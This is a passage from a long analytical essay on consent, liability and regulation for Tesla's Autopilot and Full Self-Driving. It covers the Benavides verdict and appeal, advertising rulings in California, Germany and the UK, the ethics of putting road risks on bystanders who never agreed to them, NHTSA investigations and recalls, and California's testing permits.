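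### The verdict

The jury heard the claims of design defect and failure to warn. The design claim could succeed even if McGee had understood his duty, because Florida juries can ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect when used as intended or in any other way the maker could reasonably foresee. An injury can also have more than one legal cause, so McGee's negligence did not automatically clear Tesla.

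Tesla maintained that drivers were responsible for deciding when to use a Level 2 system. Bloom pointed out that the company already made some of those decisions itself. It prevented drivers from using Autosteer or cruise control with an unfastened seatbelt or an open door, or at more than 90 mph.

*Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a Marquette University Law School post written before the trial, described the case as raising the old question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof. It suggested that jurors might be more willing to blame the designer when a company markets its product as a step towards autonomy.

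On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's commentary *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla owed only its share of the compensatory damages, which pay for the harm, but all of the punitive damages, which punish the defendant.

| Award | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
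| Compensation to the Benavides estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

The jury blamed McGee twice as much as Tesla, and his share of the blame reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. But his acceptance of responsibility did not transfer all of it to him, and Tesla had no agreement with the victims to rely on.

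What the verdict shows about warnings is less clear. Tesla argued in its motion that nobody could tell which of the plaintiffs' theories had persuaded the jury. If so, the jurors may have thought that the on-screen messages were inadequate, or that Tesla should have disabled Autopilot on that road however well it warned drivers.

### Tesla's appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

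This table compares the main arguments about design and causation in Tesla's motion with the answers the plaintiffs and their experts gave before trial.

| Tesla's argument | The plaintiffs' answer |
|---|---|
| McGee alone caused the crash, by speeding and looking for his phone. | Carmakers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and Autopilot made drivers complacent. |
| No car sold in 2019 could have stopped automatically in these conditions. | Tesla could have disabled Autopilot on that road. General Motors already restricted Super Cruise to suitable roads. |
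| McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so better monitoring would have changed nothing. | He held the wheel while looking at the floor, which a camera could have detected. |
| McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed in any car. | Without Autopilot, he would probably have paid more attention to the road. |

Tesla has a strong case on automatic braking, because it would be harsh to call a car defective for lacking a function that no other car had. Tesla tested the top-rated 2019 cars and found that none could have avoided the collision. One of the plaintiffs' experts also accepted that no Level 2 car of that year could have stopped at the stop sign by itself.

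That argument doesn't address the claim that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off Card Sound Road. Tesla's own expert acknowledged that the company could have done so in 2019. Tesla replies that Super Cruise needed tighter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. This is a real difference, but drivers who keep a hand on the wheel can also stop watching the road, as McGee did.

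The causal question is closer. Moore accepted that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and that drivers without it also run that stop sign. But the car steered itself while McGee searched the floor. In an ordinary car, he would have risked leaving the lane by looking down for long, so he would have had more reason to look up or leave the phone where it was. Nobody can be certain what he would have done, but the legal test is only what was more likely than not.

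Tesla also argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that large verdicts will lead carmakers to abandon such features. But two of the plaintiffs' main proposals, longer suspensions and a restriction to suitable roads, would have left the feature available to attentive drivers on the highways Tesla had designed it for.

In part of its appeal, Tesla argues that the trial was unfair. It says the plaintiffs' lawyers spent many hours suggesting that the company had covered up data from the car, even though Bloom had already rejected their claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Tesla also objects that jurors heard about other crashes and about Elon Musk's predictions, which McGee said had not influenced his purchase. If the appeals court agrees that this evidence was unfairly prejudicial, it could order a new trial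 without ruling on what McGee understood.

The $200 million in punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. For such damages, Florida requires proof that a carmaker showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, finding that the features were state of the art and met industry standards. Tesla argues that a federal court applying Florida law must follow that decision.

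Bloom had distinguished *Banner* before the trial because the plaintiffs before her had more evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond and continued to allow Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road. Bloom thought a jury could see this as reckless. Tesla replies that this evidence and the plaintiffs' other main evidence for punishment "crumbled away at trial".

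Even if Tesla loses that argument, the $200 million in punitive damages could be reduced. Tesla says Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it actually owes, or about $128 million. The award would be within the cap if the court instead tripled the full $129 million in compensation that the jury set. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of compensation it owes, or about $43 million.

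Several organisations filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to making carmakers adopt features that aren't standard in the industry, according to its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation emphasises that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

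The reasons for any reversal will matter more for consent than the amount of money. If the court removes only the punitive damages, a driver's acceptance will still reduce Tesla's liability but not eliminate it. If it holds that McGee's knowledge of his duty made further warning unnecessary, a statement like "I knew I was responsible" will protect companies far more than it did in Bloom's court.

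### Settlements and prosecutions

Most claims never reach a jury. In April 2024, just as the trial was due to begin, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Model X hit a highway barrier while on Autopilot. Reuters reported that the *Benavides* plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million a few months before their trial, but Tesla didn't accept. In September 2025, weeks after losing that case, Tesla settled two California lawsuits over crashes in 2019, one of which killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado.

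A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won. A settlement therefore doesn't show whether the driver's acceptance was valid. It also means that no judge or jury assesses the warnings.

Criminal courts have treated the driver's role more simply. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S was on Autopilot when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023. The driver in the Katy crash also faces a manslaughter charge.

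A driver's criminal responsibility doesn't clear the manufacturer. A criminal court decides whether the driver committed an offence, and it doesn't need to divide the fault between driver and company. A plea also doesn't settle whether the driver understood the software's limits, because it may reflect only a failure to watch the road, which remains the driver's legal duty whatever the car can do.

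### Buyers who wanted their money back

Lawsuits over Tesla's promises raise a different question from injury cases, because the buyers complain about what they paid for. In California, a group of buyers say Tesla's website falsely stated that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. They say the statement persuaded customers to pay extra for software that doesn't work. In 2025 Judge Rita Lin let them bring a class action for thousands of buyers, finding that those buyers had probably seen the statement.

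Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla appealed, arguing that nothing showed all the buyers had seen the advertising at issue. On 16 October 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, holding that the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer saw before the purchase, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

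Under the judges' reasoning, a court can't assume that thousands of customers saw a claim just because it was on a company's website. This affects how people can prove what users knew. The judges did not decide whether Tesla's statement was false or whether any buyer understood or accepted a safety risk, and the underlying lawsuit continues.

In its dispute with the California regulator, Tesla argues that nobody can buy or use these features without seeing its warnings. It also insists on individual proof of what buyers saw in its advertising. The two positions are compatible, since a driver has to dismiss a window on the touchscreen but can buy a car without visiting a particular web page. But if Tesla insists on individual proof of what buyers saw, it can hardly object when an injured person asks for individual proof of what a driver understood from its warnings.

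In 2024, eighty-eight Tesla owners in South Korea sued for refunds, complaining that the company had sold the FSD option there since about 2017 without delivering it. Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners’ Lawsuit Seeking ‘Full Self-Driving’ Refunds* (2026) reports that the Seoul Central District Court rejected their claim on 29 October 2026. The court held that the option didn't promise driving without human intervention, and that Tesla had already supplied some of the functions in the package. A recent update had brought traffic-light recognition and city driving to older cars.

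The Seoul court also found that buyers knew some functions could take a long time to arrive, because these depended on technical progress and regulators' approval. Since the buyers had accepted that uncertainty, they couldn't treat the delay as a breach of contract. The unfinished state of the product therefore helped Tesla, much as a beta label might.

This is acceptance of a commercial risk, which is easier to establish than acceptance of a physical one. A buyer can understand that software may arrive years late without knowing how it might fail on the road. The owners sought refunds, not compensation for injuries, so the court had no reason to decide whether they had accepted the danger of using FSD once it arrived.

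## People who never agreed

A Tesla owner who touches "Yes" can accept a risk to their own life, but not on behalf of a cyclist in the next lane. Even if Tesla told owners exactly how FSD fails and confirmed that they could supervise it, the cyclist still wouldn't have agreed to the risk. The couple whom George McGee's car hit near Key Largo were in this position, and so is anyone harmed by a chatbot or software agent that somebody else is using.

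People can consent to give up only their own protections. A car that makes mistakes on public roads also endangers bystanders, who aren't its users and haven't agreed to anything. The owner's consent therefore can't justify the danger to them, though something else might.

Bystanders also know less than owners. When Tesla released version 9 of FSD Beta, Elon Musk told drivers to expect "unknown issues" and to "please be paranoid", but other road users got no such message. In Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that these road users didn't know they were near a test vehicle.

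Some passengers have more choice than others. An adult who knows FSD is on can ask the friend driving to switch it off, but a child in the back seat has no real choice.

### Why nobody asks pedestrians

Requiring everyone's consent would rule out far more than beta software. In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, Steel (2026), a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, imagines someone who lives in an upstairs flat. Going out for a drive slightly raises the chance of killing a pedestrian, while staying in slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour could each veto the risk to themselves, this person could do neither. People therefore can't have a general right to refuse every risk that others impose on them.

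Everyone on the road is already exposed to learner drivers, and nobody asks a town's residents before a new model of car goes on sale there. Defenders of public testing can fairly ask why software should be treated differently.

One difference is scale. A learner's bad habit affects one car, usually with an experienced driver in the next seat, whereas a fault in an FSD release can affect every car that receives it. But Tesla can also correct the fault in all those cars at once, which no driving instructor can do. Reciprocity is a more important difference. Nearly every driver was once a learner, so most people who put up with learners have benefited from the same tolerance. A pedestrian who never drives gets no such benefit from a stranger's use of FSD.

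### When imposing a risk is fair

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), he doubted that a numerical cut-off could answer this, because the same tradition of rights forbids stealing even a penny. Another approach lets people impose risks if they compensate anyone they wrong. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both approaches.

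Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, presumes that people have a right not to face risks created by others, then asks when that right can be overridden. He tests five rules, each fixing a fault in the previous one.

| Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless | Hansson's assessment |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit outweighs it | The benefit may all go to someone else. |
| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | This would forbid most driving, because a stranger's journey does nothing for a pedestrian. |
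| it meets the previous condition, or several people face the same risk in a system that benefits that person | Drivers may endanger one another, but people can't exchange different kinds of risk, such as pollution from two different factories. |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and gain almost nothing. |
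| it belongs to an equitable system of that kind | This is his preliminary proposal. |

Ordinary driving passes the last test reasonably well, since people who never drive still depend on buses, deliveries and ambulances. A supervised feature adds little to those benefits, so pedestrians have to benefit from it mainly through safety. If a driver using FSD hits fewer pedestrians than the same driver would alone, FSD passes even the strict second rule, because pedestrians are better off with it.

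Tesla's collision figures are poor evidence on this point. They count a collision only if it sets off a restraint such as an airbag or changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h, and a car is far heavier than a person. If a 1,900 kg car travelling at 48 km/h (30 mph) hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries them along, the impact slows the car by about:

48 × 75/(1,900 + 75) = 1.8 km/h

A pedestrian could die in a collision that is well below Tesla's threshold for a minor one and might not trigger the airbags. Tesla may record such crashes another way, but pedestrians can learn little about their own risk from a safety advantage measured by these definitions.

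The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that people who impose risks have a moral duty to describe those risks in a way they can justify to others, according to a review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. A company could hardly justify its treatment of pedestrians by citing a figure that may leave most of them out.

Most people endangered by a faulty car are not harmed, so it is less obvious that anyone has wronged them. In 2021, for example, a Tesla swerved towards pedestrians in Seattle but did not hurt them. Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people narrows their options even if they never notice, much as laying traps limits where someone can safely walk. Another review, in Jotwell (2013), objects that this is a metaphor, and the pedestrians could still cross the street. But they had a simpler complaint, which is that someone had risked their safety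 for a result in which they had no clear stake.

### Lives saved later

Defenders of early release can reply that delay kills people too, and that those people haven't agreed to it. If testing in public produces much safer cars a few years sooner, it may prevent more deaths than it causes. In a made-up example, early release causes 100 extra deaths and later prevents 500. Whether that is fair depends on who dies and who is saved.

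| Group | Extra deaths during testing | Deaths prevented later | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 40 | 460 | 420 fewer deaths |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 60 | 40 | 20 more deaths |
| Everyone | 100 | 500 | 400 fewer deaths |

The total is a strong argument for early release, but pedestrians and cyclists are worse off. Hansson's last rule forbids early release unless they gain in some other way. If better software later saved 140 pedestrians and cyclists instead of 40, each group would benefit and the objection would be much weaker.

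*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by independent experts for the European Commission, takes a similar position. It recommends that no category of road user face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Benefits such as less congestion or pollution can't make up for extra injuries.

The argument that customer testing speeds up learning also assumes that customers' driving teaches a company things it couldn't learn more safely. With billions of miles of data, Tesla has probably seen rare situations that a small test fleet would miss. But Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo told Consumer Reports that they confined their tests to private tracks or used trained safety drivers. Waymo now runs driverless taxis, though in far fewer places than Tesla offers FSD. A company can therefore develop a self-driving car without using customers as testers, and Tesla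 would need to show that using them saves enough time to justify the added risk.

### Rules borrowed from medicine

Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, note that even during the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release vaccines first and test their safety afterwards. They propose adapting three principles from medical research:

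- **Informed consent.** Developers tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.
- **Standard of care.** Medical researchers generally can't withhold a proven treatment to test a new one, so developers should leave proven safety features in place.
- **Adverse event reporting.** Developers report harms, which could inform the public or trigger a halt once the harms pass an agreed threshold.

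In another of their examples, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to study whether emotions spread. The consent principle suits this case because Facebook could have asked those users, whereas a pedestrian can opt out of a road test only by staying away from roads.

The standard of care does more for bystanders, because it protects people who can't be asked for consent. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber had switched off its Volvo's emergency braking to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour while its own software drove. That is an understandable engineering reason, but the standard would have required Uber to have evidence first that its replacement protected pedestrians at least as well.

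In a supervised car, the driver's attention is arguably part of the standard of care. If FSD makes drivers less attentive, it weakens an existing safeguard even when every other safety system stays on.

Goedicke and colleagues compare road tests with emergency research on unconscious patients. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) describes the rules for this research as a "narrow exception" to informed consent. Researchers must consult the community and publish the results. Under the current regulations on eCFR, the government's online version, they must also disclose the risks publicly beforehand and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They need the FDA's written authorisation before they start, according to FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors*.

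This is a useful model for a road test, but weak in one respect. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* explains that the exception applies only if the treatment may benefit the subject. An experimental drug might save the unconscious patient, but a pedestrian gains nothing comparable from a passing test car. Steel notes that researchers must consider what the community tells them but don't have to follow it, so it is too generous to say, as the manual does, that the community in essence "consents".

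Research that endangers outsiders is a closer parallel. In infection-challenge studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who might then infect their neighbours. American regulations protect the volunteers but, according to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, mention no duty to reduce risks to third parties. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes two responses. Researchers can seek consent from the people or communities at risk, or isolate the volunteers until the danger to others is close to zero. A carmaker could similarly isolate its car by testing it on a closed track, but eventually it has to try the car in real traffic.

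Researchers sometimes have good reason not to ask passers-by for consent. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes how researchers sent two robotic rubbish bins, secretly steered by people nearby, into New York plazas without asking passers-by for permission. This seems acceptable because the study posed minimal risk. A rolling bin is less likely than a car to kill someone.

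### Permission from an elected government

A community can set laws for how people drive, even though no single pedestrian can forbid a journey. Steel argues that researchers who obey the law of a reasonably democratic state already have the community permission they need. Consulting residents directly may improve a project, but it isn't usually required to start one. Permission through law is probably the most workable substitute for individual consent, because it gives bystanders a say without giving each of them a veto.

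But permission to drive under the traffic laws doesn't cover running red lights, which federal regulators are investigating FSD for. Officials also need enough information from companies to judge the risk, as Goedicke and colleagues point out.

It is also debatable whether a government has approved something it never considered. Steel thinks compliance with general law is enough until the state imposes a specific requirement. That is sensible for minor changes to a car, but less convincing if a company avoids the rules for road tests by classifying its software as driver assistance, as Bryant Walker Smith argued Tesla had done in California. A testing permit is better evidence of public permission.

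### Test drivers, customers and driverless taxis

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends identifying who faces a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. Bystanders face the risk in all three arrangements below, but the beneficiaries and decision-makers differ.

| | Company test driver | Customer who supervises | Driverless taxi under permit |
|---|---|---|---|
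| Who decides when the software drives | The company | Mainly the customer | The company, within its permit |
| Who benefits immediately | Mainly the company | The customer and the company | Passengers and the company |
| Who corrects mistakes on the road | A trained employee | A customer without special training | Nobody in the car |

A company road test is the closest to a medical experiment. Bystanders bear a risk so that a company can learn, which Goedicke and colleagues consider unjust unless the public shares the benefits. But the company has a great deal of control over the test, since it can choose the route, limit the length of a shift and check that the driver is watching. The Uber crash shows why it has to use that control. The car had a safety driver, but the driver was looking down.

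When the driver is a paying customer, bystanders depend on the attention of someone the company didn't choose and can't easily dismiss. The European experts suggest that a safety driver could protect "uninformed road users" during tests, but they also want the company to prove that such measures work. Tesla would have difficulty proving that customers who look at their phones protect other road users.

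The owner's consent still matters to bystanders, because an owner who turns on FSD helps impose the risk on them. Tesla could tell owners on the opt-in screen that they are also accepting a risk for people who have no say, which might make some owners more careful.

Public permission and a safety threshold make most sense for driverless taxis. These taxis don't rely on a human driver paying attention, and a regulator can compare a service's record with that of human drivers on the same streets, separately for pedestrians and cyclists, before letting it expand. The company also has no driver to blame. But because nobody aboard can correct a mistake, the company needs strong evidence of safety before the first driverless trip.

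### What bystanders could have instead of a choice

Bystanders could at least receive notice. A city could announce a road test in advance, and a light on the car could show when software is driving, so that a pedestrian could wait before stepping out. But seeing the light isn't the same as agreeing to the risk. If courts treated it as agreement, companies could argue that pedestrians who saw the light had accepted the risk, much as they argue that owners accepted it on the touchscreen.

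A safety threshold would protect people who never notice the light. The European experts would apply theirs to each new model or update, so a bad release couldn't pass because the fleet's average was good. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, welcomed the experts' work but wanted a stronger stance on the baseline. Tesla may replace a version of FSD before anyone can measure its injury rate, so regulators checking compliance would have to rely largely on near misses and on tests of particular functions, such as recognising traffic lights.

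Compensation is a compromise between banning a useful but risky activity and leaving its victims to bear the harm, as the philosopher Endörfer argues. It would work better if injured bystanders didn't first have to prove whether the driver or the software was at fault. One such bystander, Dillon Angulo, waited more than six years for a verdict against Tesla, and the company is still appealing it. No payment can compensate someone who has died, so compensation can only supplement a safety threshold.

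Few pedestrians would study a company's data, but an independent committee could do it for them, as happens in emergency research. It could review injuries and near misses after each update and suspend any version that put pedestrians at greater risk.

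## What regulators require in place of consent

Governments can limit the risks of an unfinished feature instead of relying on users' consent. A regulator can stop a company from giving the feature a misleading name, order a repair, or keep the feature off the road until it passes tests. Some of these measures help owners understand the risks they are accepting. Others reduce the danger regardless of what owners understand, so they also protect people who never agreed to it.

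### Rules on names and advertising

From May 2021, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website, where it also claimed that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations of false advertising in November 2023. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025.

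On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading and broke state law. According to the decision, as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading people through ambiguity, and "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

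The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using the word in its Californian marketing and kept both licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" because the word "Supervised" made clear that a driver must supervise.

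Tesla complied but sued in California Superior Court to overturn the finding. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports Tesla's complaint that the DMV called no consumer witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. Tesla has a point, since testimony from confused buyers would have made the DMV's case stronger. But Tesla's own evidence doesn't help it much. Electrek reports that a poll presented by Tesla's expert found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do.

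The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports two broader objections that Tesla had raised earlier. Tesla said the DMV had known about the names for years and implicitly approved them, and that restricting them violated its right to free speech. The first is a fair complaint about a slow regulator, although buyers weren't responsible for the delay. The second largely depends on whether the names mislead, because American courts don't protect misleading commercial speech.

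A regulator can act without proving what each buyer saw. Having to prove this was the obstacle in the class action over Tesla's hardware claims. The DMV had to show only that the advertising was misleading, but people who had already bought the software received no money from its decision.

Rules on names improve consent by removing a false impression that later warnings would struggle to correct, but owners still don't learn from them how the feature fails. A California law in force since 2023 is meant to provide some of that information. When a company sells a car with partial automation, or adds the feature through an update, it must give the owner a separate notice describing the feature's functions and limitations. The law doesn't require failure rates, so a company can comply with a list much like the one in Tesla's manual.

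A Munich court considered the same problem earlier, in July 2020. It sided with the Wettbewerbszentrale, a business-funded body that polices unfair competition, and barred Tesla from advertising "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving". The judges thought these phrases suggested a car that could drive without human intervention. A higher court later lifted the ban, on condition that Tesla explain Autopilot's limits to German customers on its website. On that approach, a company can use a bold name if it clearly explains the product's limits, which is roughly what Tesla argues in California. The experiment with "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist" gives reason to doubt this, because accurate information didn't fully correct what drivers inferred from the name and emphasis.

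The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes misleading marketing a crime. Section 78 lets ministers reserve words and symbols for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, and a business that uses them for anything else commits an offence. Section 79 covers marketing likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely and legally drive itself. Both offences carry up to two years in prison. The government consulted on a list of reserved terms in 2025 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

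Each offence makes up for a weakness in the other. A list of banned words is easy to obey, but a company can get around it by inventing a new term. A rule against confusing marketing would cover the new term, though it leaves honest companies less sure of what they may say about a system that does most of the driving. A prosecutor using section 79 has to show only that confusion was likely, so the case could succeed without consumer witnesses.

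### Investigations and recalls

In the United States, a carmaker doesn't need federal approval to release a driver-assistance feature. NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not the driver agreed to that risk. It begins with a preliminary evaluation, may upgrade that to an engineering analysis, and can then seek a recall.

In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable an FSD Beta setting that let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Drivers had chosen the setting themselves, but NHTSA considered it a safety risk.

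In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta because the software could go straight ahead from a turn-only lane, enter a junction without fully stopping at a stop sign, or respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars as a precaution. Tesla had warned drivers that they would have to correct such mistakes, but NHTSA still treated the mistakes as a defect.

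A recall puts a public description of the fault on record and requires the company to notify owners, even when the fix is a wireless software update. An ordinary update may arrive with only a line about general improvements. Musk objected that calling a wireless update a "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong", and the word does suggest a trip to a garage, which the owners didn't need to make.

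Tesla recalled 2 million cars in December 2023 after NHTSA found that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak to prevent foreseeable misuse. The company added alerts and restrictions. Four months later the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the changes were adequate, because cars that had received them were still crashing. It noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy to reverse. Owners could therefore decline a safeguard that also protected everyone around them.

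NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility bears more directly on consent, because it examines whether FSD warns drivers when poor visibility impairs its cameras. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026, with nine crashes under review, one of them fatal, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002). The summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises the concern that FSD didn't recognise common conditions such as glare, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

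Tesla began developing a better way to detect impaired cameras on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data prevented it from identifying every crash consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for further information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) states that the drivers may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. If so, the opt-in screen and repeated reminders had failed to convey even the driver's basic duty when it mattered.

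A driver can usually see fog or a low sun through the windscreen. But the view doesn't reveal whether the software is coping, especially if it coped on the same road last week. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for details that would also be useful to an owner:

- which conditions FSD can't recognise as a problem
- how long it takes to recognise a problem, alert the driver and hand back control
- how far away it can detect and identify objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions
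- how many miles Tesla's cars have driven each month with FSD, with Autopilot and manually

Owners may never see the answers manufacturers give regulators. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings show*, question how much the public can learn from NHTSA's redacted records. Even an unredacted report that FSD was on wouldn't establish that it caused the crash.

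The agency also wants all material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. In *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, the Chinese motoring column 试驾备忘录 (2026) reports that Musk defends this choice by arguing that conflicting signals from different sensors confuse the software and create a greater danger. Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the problem with glare, but NHTSA said almost a year later that it didn't know which cars had it.

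NHTSA's choice of remedy matters as much as its finding. If it obtained only an earlier alert, drivers would know more about when to take over, but the software would not detect hazards any better in fog. Adding a sensor or preventing FSD from running in those conditions would depend less on the driver. Either could reduce safety somewhat if drivers do worse in fog by themselves, so NHTSA would need to compare driving with and without FSD in the same conditions.

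NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD, covering 2.88 million cars. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), from China's state news agency 新华社, says NHTSA had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports described cars running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Some owners complained that Tesla had neither fixed the fault nor admitted it. An owner's acceptance of the risk would be a particularly poor excuse here, because people crossing on green are relying on cars to obey the law.

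Investigations of this kind are slow. In early December 2026, the Chinese column still described the visibility inquiry as unresolved, more than two years after NHTSA opened it and three years after the fatal crash. By then the inquiry covered about 3.2 million cars. In the meantime, Tesla had released many versions of FSD, including V15, which changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather. NHTSA could find a version defective after most cars had stopped using it. If the agency acted sooner, it would have evidence from fewer crashes and a greater risk of restricting a feature that helps most drivers. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* notes that the investigation's upgrade in March could give the agency grounds to seek a recall but doesn't guarantee one.

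### Permits for public testing

California regulates self-driving tests before they begin. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* prohibits operating a car in autonomous mode on public roads except as the state's rules permit. When Tesla released FSD Beta in 2020, those rules required companies to train their test drivers, show that they could pay $5 million in damages, and report crashes and each time a driver had to take over. Tesla held a testing permit, but it treated FSD Beta as Level 2 driver assistance, which the rules didn't cover.

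Widen and Koopman (2021) disputed this classification in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* Bryant Walker Smith also disputed it but reached a slightly different conclusion.

| | Classification of FSD Beta | Consequence in California |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Level 2, because the driver must supervise | No permit needed |
| California DMV in early 2022 | Level 2, judging by what the software could then do | No permit needed unless it becomes more capable |
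| Smith | Driver assistance in function, automated driving in aim | The testing rules apply |
| Widen and Koopman | Level 3 or 4, judging by what Tesla designed it to do | Tesla needs a permit to deploy it |

In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), an essay for the legal news site JURIST, Widen and Koopman compare Tesla's advertising with the definition of Level 4 in the J3016 standard. The standard assigns a level according to the maker's design intent. A system designed for trips with "no action required" from the person in the driver's seat closely fits the Level 4 definition. They argue that poor performance doesn't lower the level, since software can be an unsafe attempt at Level 4.

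Widen and Koopman also examined Tesla's letters to the DMV. In November 2020 Tesla wrote that FSD's current abilities "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", and in December it described the future "final release" as Level 2. They found no clear statement about the level of the beta itself. Their reading is rather distrustful, because a regulator would naturally have taken the letters to mean that FSD was Level 2. But it does reveal a gap, since Tesla could leave a product in beta and never make a final release.

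California's law covers technology with the "capability" to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Smith argues that software can have that capability before it can drive safely, much as some children can drive a car but not safely. Otherwise the law on testing with a human driver would cover nothing, because any system that needed the driver would fall outside the law.

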